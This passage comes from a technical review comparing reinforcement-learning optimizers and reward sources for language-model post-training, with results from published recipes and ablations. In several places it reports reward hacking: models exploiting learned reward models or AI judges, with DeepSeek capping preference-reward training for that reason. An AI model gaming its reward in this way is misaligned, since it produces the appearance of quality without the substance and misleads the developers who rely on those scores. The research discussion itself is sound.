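In the table, math training with a checker raised AlpacaEval from 4.3 to 29.9, but much of this gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the starting model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after math training. The same training raised the AlpacaEval score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer users, only from 20.8 to 23.3.

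### Smaller reward models, length and style

Two smaller reward models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, gave AlpacaEval scores of 54.0 and 53.5 on chat prompts. Both scores are below the larger model's 61.2 but far above those of every run that used only a checker. On Arena-Hard, the smaller reward models scored slightly higher than the larger one (80.3 and 81.3, compared with 79.4). All three share a developer and preference data, so the comparison tests the effect of model size more than the effect of different human judgments.

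Training on chat prompts made answers longer. The median AlpacaEval response was 729 tokens after chat training with the reward model and about 440 after training with a checker. AlpacaEval's length control should remove most of the benefit of longer answers. On Arena-Hard, a correction for length and markdown formatting lowered the chat-trained model from 79.4 to 77.0 and the math-trained one from 64.2 to 62.8, so the gap between them shrank by only one point.

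The exact score of 61.2 is less certain than the gap. Before length control, the model trained on chat prompts won 68.8% of comparisons and the one trained on math and chat won 68.1%. Length control lowered the chat-trained model's score by 7.6 points and the other's by 14.1, even though the chat-trained model wrote longer answers. With a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model still led by a wide margin, but scores were much lower, at 21.9 compared with 8.9 for math training with a checker. Changing only the judge thus reduced the gap from 31.3 AlpacaEval points to 13.0.

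### Why chat training can improve math

Training on the chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 79.2, even though only 4.4% of them concerned mathematics or statistics. One likely reason is that the reward model's scores partly reflect whether a response is correct. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code before choosing the better response. On JudgeBench, which uses pairs of responses to difficult questions, the two smaller reward models in Yin and colleagues' study picked the right response just over 69% of the time, compared with 59.7% for ArmoRM, an older reward model.

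Qwen models may also need very little information from the reward to improve on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama or OLMo2 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama. The cause is disputed. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of them, which suggests that it had seen them before. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers another explanation, that even random updates can make it easier for the model to use an ability it already has.

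Yin and colleagues did not run a random-reward control. Memorized problems can't explain all of their gains, because the trained models they plotted also improved on AIME 2026, an exam held after Qwen3's release. But similar MATH500 scores don't show that models learn mathematics equally well from training with a checker and with a reward model, since both may have brought out skills from pretraining.

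In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B some supervised training and then used GRPO on chat prompts scored by a reward model, math prompts scored by a checker, or an equal mix of the two. They trained versions with and without written reasoning before the answer. The results here are for the versions without it.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
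|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 13.0 | 26.8 |
| Chat | 18.8 | 46.7 |
| Chat and math | 21.4 | 36.6 |
| Math | 21.5 | 25.3 |

Training on chat produced about two-thirds of the math gain that training on math did, but training on math did not improve chat performance. Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry, but the doubts about Qwen do not apply to this result.

Chat training doesn't always help math. It lowered math scores in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, perhaps because their starting model had more math ability to lose or because their reward model favored long answers.

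The training method can also affect how well math training transfers to other tasks, even when the math scores end up fairly close. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on math either with GRPO or by imitating a stronger model's solutions. The better imitation run raised the average math score from 27.7 to 49.8 but cut the average on conversation, instruction-following and other non-reasoning tests from 45.7 to 21.1. GRPO raised the math average to 53.8 and the non-reasoning average to 53.2.

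### Consequences for comparing optimizers

If a reward model rewards correctness, math and chat partly test the same ability in an optimizer. An algorithm that wins on both may be good at learning from noisy preferences, or just at reinforcing correct answers under either reward. Running two optimizers on the same math problems, once with a checker and once with a reward model, would help distinguish these explanations. Because the prompts would be the same in both runs, they could not explain a change in which optimizer wins.

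The size of the reward's effect also matters. Bhaskar and colleagues varied the reward, the prompts and the optimizer but kept the same starting model and judge, so their results are easier to compare than results from separate studies. In each row below, the second score comes from GRPO on chat prompts with their usual Skywork reward model.

| What changed | AlpacaEval | Difference |
|---|---|---|
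| Math with a checker to chat with a reward model | 25.3 → 46.7 | 21.4 |
| ArmoRM to the Skywork reward model | 30.9 → 46.7 | 15.8 |
| DPO to GRPO | 34.6 → 46.7 | 12.1 |
| PPO to GRPO | 40.2 → 46.7 | 6.5 |

Here the reward model mattered more than the choice between PPO and GRPO, and somewhat more than replacing DPO, which trained on pairs sampled before training began. But the gaps between optimizers were not small, and they varied by model. Across the four models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained after supervised fine-tuning, GRPO beat PPO by 4 to 16 points on three and trailed it by 5 on the fourth.

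Online optimizers differed by about 4 to 8 AlpacaEval points in the Lanchantin and colleagues and DPPO studies, well below the 31.3 points between Yin and colleagues' best and worst runs. This comparison is rough because the models and judges differed. Replacing the checker on math prompts changed the score by only 4.4 points, about as much as some changes of optimizer.

The training budget could also affect such comparisons. With 5,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000, Yin and colleagues' model improved from 76.4 to 79.2 on MATH500 and from 34.8 to 61.2 on AlpacaEval. The larger run also had four times as many updates, so the extra prompts may not account for all of the improvement. Still, an optimizer comparison that stops once math scores level off could end long before the differences on chat are clear.

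### What comparisons cannot reveal

Better optimization can't supply information missing from the preference data. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 units in total.

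If A's improvement were worth only 0.1, every comparison would come out the same, but B would be the better model by 0.3 units. An algorithm that uses only the comparisons gets the same input in both cases, so whichever model it chooses will be wrong in one of them.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that the resulting loss can be large. The proof assumes that pretraining has given the model m fixed strategies for answering, and that post-training only changes which strategy the model uses for each prompt. There are far more possible prompts than strategies or internal representations, so the model can't match every prompt to its ideal strategy. If it could, it would use A's answer on the medical prompt and B's on the other two, and the conflict would disappear.

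Their assumptions about the data are generous. For any prompt and any two strategies, a labeler always identifies the better response, and the algorithm can request as many comparisons as it likes during training. Even so, for every pretrained model and every algorithm there is some set of true utilities for which

average utility of the best attainable model / average utility of the trained model ≥ c√m,

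where c is a constant. Four times as many strategies double this lower bound.

The order of the proof explains why switching from PPO to GRPO or DPO wouldn't help. Zhao and colleagues first fix the comparisons, which determine the model the algorithm will produce. They then choose utilities that agree with every comparison but make that model a poor one. A different optimizer might produce a different model, but different utilities could then be chosen to make that model poor too. The theorem covers all such algorithms and doesn't rank them.

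It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that ordinary chat training loses this much. Noise in the labels can even help, because under the Bradley-Terry formula people choose more consistently when the difference is larger, so enough repeated choices would reveal how strong their preferences are. This works only if the formula is right. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that grows with m itself for a version in which the odds are the ratio of the two utilities. Whitfill and Slocum add that people would nearly always reject both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the formula would treat fixing either one as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, so they lack the repeated choices this method needs.

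This problem matters for GRPO because it gives extra weight to prompts with closely spaced scores. With a checker, a reward of 1 means the problem was solved, whatever the prompt, so a developer can at least measure how the weighting affects the number solved. But comparisons within each prompt can't show whether a small improvement on one prompt is worth more than a large one on another.

Changing the objective can reduce some losses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies a related problem in which users disagree. It compares RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in its analysis, with Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat in a majority of comparisons. Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee in this setting, while RLHF and DPO can do much worse, especially under a KL limit. But Nash learning can't always find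 the policy with the highest average utility.

Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning is especially vulnerable because checking and backtracking help on hard problems but look wasteful on easy ones. For each of 50 questions, they paired two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. Yin and colleagues' math gains don't contradict this, since their models wrote short solutions, with medians of 433 to 557 tokens on MATH500. Bhaskar and colleagues avoided the problem in their reasoning models by showing the reward model only the final answer. When the reward model also scored the reasoning, the average across their benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4.

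A more general remedy is to ask people how much better one response is than another. In Zhao and colleagues' framework, a number of these ratings proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. Whitfill and Slocum collected ratings for more than 25,000 pairs by asking annotators how much they would pay for the improvement. This took annotators roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing a response. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out ratings with 56% less squared error than one trained with DPO on the choices alone.

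## The algorithms chosen at each stage of published training recipes

Developers of a general-purpose assistant usually train one model on both kinds of reward, and their published recipes show whether they switch algorithms between stages. The table covers Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), R1 and V4 from DeepSeek, and Rufus-Air from Amazon. V4 and Rufus-Air date from 2026.

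| Model | Training on preferences or a judge's scores | Training on verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | DPO | PPO |
| OLMo 2, 7B and 13B | DPO | PPO |
| Olmo 3 Think | GRPO | GRPO, in the same run, after DPO on reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO, for the last 400 steps | GRPO |
| DeepSeek-V4 | GRPO | GRPO, with a separate model for each domain |
| Rufus-Air | GRPO | GSPO for math and code, GRPO for tool use |

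The six choices are not independent. OLMo 2 adopted Tülu 3's order of stages, V4 kept most of DeepSeek's earlier GRPO settings, and Amazon adapted training software from the group that released GLM-4.5. Teams can end up using the same algorithm because working code for it already exists.

### Ai2: DPO, then reinforcement learning

Tülu 3 starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues with DPO on preference pairs, and ends with PPO on math problems and instruction-following tasks that a program can check. Ai2's researchers also tried PPO on preference data, where it scored about as well as DPO but took far longer to run. They chose DPO for that stage, so the use of different algorithms in the preference and final stages mostly reflects running time.

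*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order of stages. In the last stage, the researchers tried KL weights from 0.03 to 0.1 and chose 0.07 for the 7B model and 0.1 for the 13B. They initialized each value model from the reward model, the step that Yuan and colleagues later blamed for PPO's collapse on long math solutions. OLMo 2 didn't have this problem, possibly because its solutions were much shorter.

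In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 kept the three stages but replaced PPO with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. It also used DPO for a different purpose, to improve reasoning in its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, so this stage provides little evidence about how to train on human preferences. Each of the 200,000 preference pairs treats a response from Qwen3 32B as better than one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B, without a person or judge comparing the two.

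It worked well for that purpose. Training a 7B model to imitate the better responses lowered its average on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The researchers also tested DPO and reinforcement learning separately, with one run of each:

| Training of the 7B model | Average of ten tests | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (checkable instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
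| Supervised only | 70.1 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Then DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Then GRPO | 71.9 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Then DPO and GRPO | 74.1 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO helped more than GRPO on code in this ablation, although it had made code models worse in Xu and colleagues' experiments. However, the ablation compares stages rather than algorithms, because DPO learned from a stronger model's responses while GRPO learned from the policy's own responses and a reward.

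The GRPO stage bears more directly on transfer, because Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on chat with an algorithm it had developed mostly on math. The stage used about 105,000 prompts, roughly a fifth of them general chat and the rest math, code and checkable instructions. A language model scored the chat responses from 0 to 1, comparing them with a reference answer where there was one. Reinforcement learning took too much computing power for the team to try every combination, so it tested changes to the algorithm mainly on math and ran the full mixture only occasionally, to check that training stayed stable. For the 7B model, generating responses took about 14 times as much computing power as updating the weights.

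The 32B model shows how the two kinds of task can come apart later in training.

| Olmo 3 Think 32B | AIME 2025 | IFBench (checkable instructions) | Safety | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 66.2 | 37.0 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| After DPO | 70.7 | 34.4 | 65.3 | 78.6 |
| After 750 steps of GRPO | 72.5 | 47.6 | 68.8 | 74.2 |
| After 2,300 steps of GRPO | 78.1 | 68.1 | 83.6 | 69.1 |

By step 2,300, the model had lost its entire AlpacaEval gain from DPO, while its math, instruction-following and safety scores were the highest yet. The 9.5-point drop is much larger than the spread of about 1.2 points between repeated evaluations. A developer who watched only math would have kept training, and Ai2 noted that performance had not yet leveled off when it stopped the run.

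Ai2 writes that removing the KL penalty did not lead to overoptimization. The AlpacaEval scores give some reason to doubt this for the 32B model, but they don't settle it. The policy may have learned to exploit the judge that scored its chat responses, or the checkable instructions, which made up more than a quarter of the prompts, may have made those responses worse. When the researchers trained a 7B model on such instructions alone, higher IFEval scores went with lower AlpacaEval scores. Mixing in other prompts prevented this at 7B, where the final model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 50.6 to 52.1. Plotting the judge's scores on chat prompts against AlpacaEval scores would help distinguish the two explanations at 32B.

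### DeepSeek: the same algorithm, with limits on the preference reward

DeepSeek used GRPO for all of R1's reinforcement learning but was wary of learned rewards from the start. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, traces the decisions in the first version of the R1 report. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, because it had found that a neural reward model could be hacked in large-scale training. It also gave up on reward models that score each step of a solution, partly for the same reason.

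The final R1 still needed to be helpful and harmless, which rules could not measure. DeepSeek trained it in four stages: supervised training on a small set of reasoning examples, GRPO with rule-based rewards, more supervised training, and GRPO with both rules and reward models. According to DeepSeek's later account of R1, published in *Nature* in 2025, the last stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400, because more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 for this stage because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

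The 400-step limit is consistent with the overoptimization curve, but it isn't evidence that GRPO is the best algorithm for preferences. Another algorithm might have reached a higher peak in true quality, or reached the same peak in fewer steps and needed a shorter limit.

V4 separates the two kinds of training further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialist models, each trained with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO on rewards for its own domain. The GRPO settings were close to those of earlier DeepSeek models. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model with the policy itself, which judges responses against a written rubric. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with very little human annotation. But a judge that shares the policy's weights could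 also share the policy's mistakes, as the related judges in Google's benchmark may have done.

Earlier DeepSeek models ended with a round of reinforcement learning on mixed rewards. For V4, DeepSeek replaced this with on-policy distillation, in which one student model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities on them. The student minimizes

w₁ KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ KL(π ‖ π₂) + …,

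where π is the student, π₁, π₂ and so on are the specialists, and the weights w reflect how important each specialist is. This avoids adding a math score to a helpfulness score, whose scales may have nothing in common.

Distillation also has a variance problem. Suppose the student gives each of two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5, and the specialist gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.22. An estimate from one sampled token is either −0.47 or 0.92. These two values average 0.22, but each is far from it. Earlier methods used such estimates as advantages in a reinforcement learning update. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, so it calculates the divergence over the whole vocabulary.

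V4 is somewhat better evidence for GRPO than R1 is. DeepSeek trained each specialist separately, so it could have picked a different algorithm for each domain, but it used GRPO for all of them. This shows that GRPO was good enough for DeepSeek on both kinds of task, but not that it would rank first on either. DeepSeek may have chosen GRPO partly because it already had years of experience with the algorithm and software built for it.

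### Amazon: eight stages in order of risk

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, give the most detailed account of how settings changed between stages. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, and gave it supervised training followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning:

| Stage | Algorithm | Source of the reward | KL weight | Responses per prompt |
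|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, science and puzzles | GSPO | Answer checkers | 0 | 16 |
| Programming contests | GSPO | Tests | 0, later 10⁻⁶ | 64 |
| Instruction following | GRPO | Programs and an AI judge | not stated | 16 |
| General tool use | GRPO | Programs | not stated | 64 |
| Software and terminal tasks | GRPO | Tests | not stated | 32 |
| Web search | GRPO, no division by the standard deviation | AI judge | 10⁻³ | 16 |
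| Preferences | GRPO | Reward model | not stated | 5 |

The order depends mainly on how easily the policy could exploit each reward. The preference stage comes last so that the policy spends as little time as possible training on a reward it can exploit. The researchers put instruction following early, even though an AI judge scores it, because the policy could already do most of what the judge was checking. They report that this order worked but don't claim it is the best one.

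Amazon used GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of single tokens, for math and contest problems. It then used GRPO for every later stage, including two with exact rewards from programs and tests, so the switch didn't coincide with the move from verifiable rewards to preferences. The researchers call GSPO a practical choice because it is more stable when a mixture-of-experts model writes long responses, but they don't explain the switch to GRPO. Different people led most of the stages, which may be the reason.

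They also argue that online training is preferable to DPO in the preference stage because it applies the reward to the policy's own outputs. They did not test this, though the controlled comparisons of offline and online training also suggest that online training works better.

#### An ablation under a noisy judge

The one direct test of an algorithm's design comes from the web-search stage. The questions have known answers, but a language model grades the responses, gives partial credit and sometimes grades identical answers differently. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which can make 0.1 points of partial credit count as much as a full point.

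The researchers ran GRPO with and without the division and changed nothing else. The version without it scored higher at every matching evaluation, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8, against 49.7 to 58.7. This agrees with what Li, Zhang and colleagues found on chat. But the researchers ran each version only once, and the validation set had 200 questions, so a 6-point gap at a single evaluation could be chance. The repeated leads are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from the same two runs. Amazon also didn't repeat the test in a stage with exact rewards, so the result doesn't show whether the division matters less there.

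The researchers also kept GRPO's averaging over each response's length, which Dr. GRPO removes. Their search agents produced between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens per attempt, and the longest attempts would have dominated the updates without the averaging. Ai2, which also built its algorithm on GRPO, made the opposite choice for Olmo 3 and weighted every token equally to avoid a length bias.

#### The preference stage

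For the last stage, Amazon used an open reward model from the Skywork family and subtracted a penalty for long answers. It chose the 29th iteration as the final model, when training had covered less than a third of the 75,815 available prompts at 768 per iteration. The win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on IFBench and the AIME exams that the team monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points.

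Judging by what the researchers tested, the choice of prompts needed more care than the choice of optimizer. They took their prompts from HH-RLHF, and training on the unfiltered set damaged coding and instruction following. With prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning got worse. Prompts with complex instructions didn't work either, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response had followed them. The researchers report no comparison of GRPO with GSPO, PPO or DPO for this stage.

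### What changed settings show

Lambert notes that many of these algorithms can be tuned to fit a particular task. Developers who kept GRPO for both kinds of reward still changed how they ran it. DeepSeek shortened the training and lowered the temperature. Amazon added a KL penalty and dropped the division when a noisy judge supplied the reward. During the search stage, the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty but reached only 0.94 with it.

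These changes suggest that settings tuned on math don't carry over to preferences. But a changed setting alone is weak evidence that the kind of reward was responsible, because settings also changed between tasks with exact rewards. Amazon sampled 16 responses per math problem and 64 per programming problem, and doubled the lower clipping limit. Ai2 went from a KL weight of up to 0.1 in OLMo 2 to none in Olmo 3, although both models trained on checkable math. The evidence is stronger when the developers give reward errors as the reason for a change, as DeepSeek did for its step limit and Amazon for dropping the division.

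Some developers avoid the problem by leaving out learned rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that finishes its training with a variant of GRPO on verifiable rewards alone. A program can check the answer to every prompt in that stage, so the developers didn't have to train a reward model whose noise might dominate the updates. Their choice shows that they took the noise seriously, but it provides no evidence about how their algorithm would perform with noisy rewards.

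### Closed laboratories

The leading closed laboratories were fairly open about their algorithms in 2022. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper names PPO and describes its KL penalty, and Anthropic's paper on the HH-RLHF data also reports using PPO. Both papers cover preference training and were written before verifiable rewards became common.

OpenAI's system card for o1, its 2024 reasoning model, attributes the model's reasoning to large-scale reinforcement learning but doesn't give the algorithm, the KL weight or the number of steps. It also doesn't specify whether the same optimizer handled both correctness and preferences, and it includes no comparison of algorithms on both kinds of reward at that scale.
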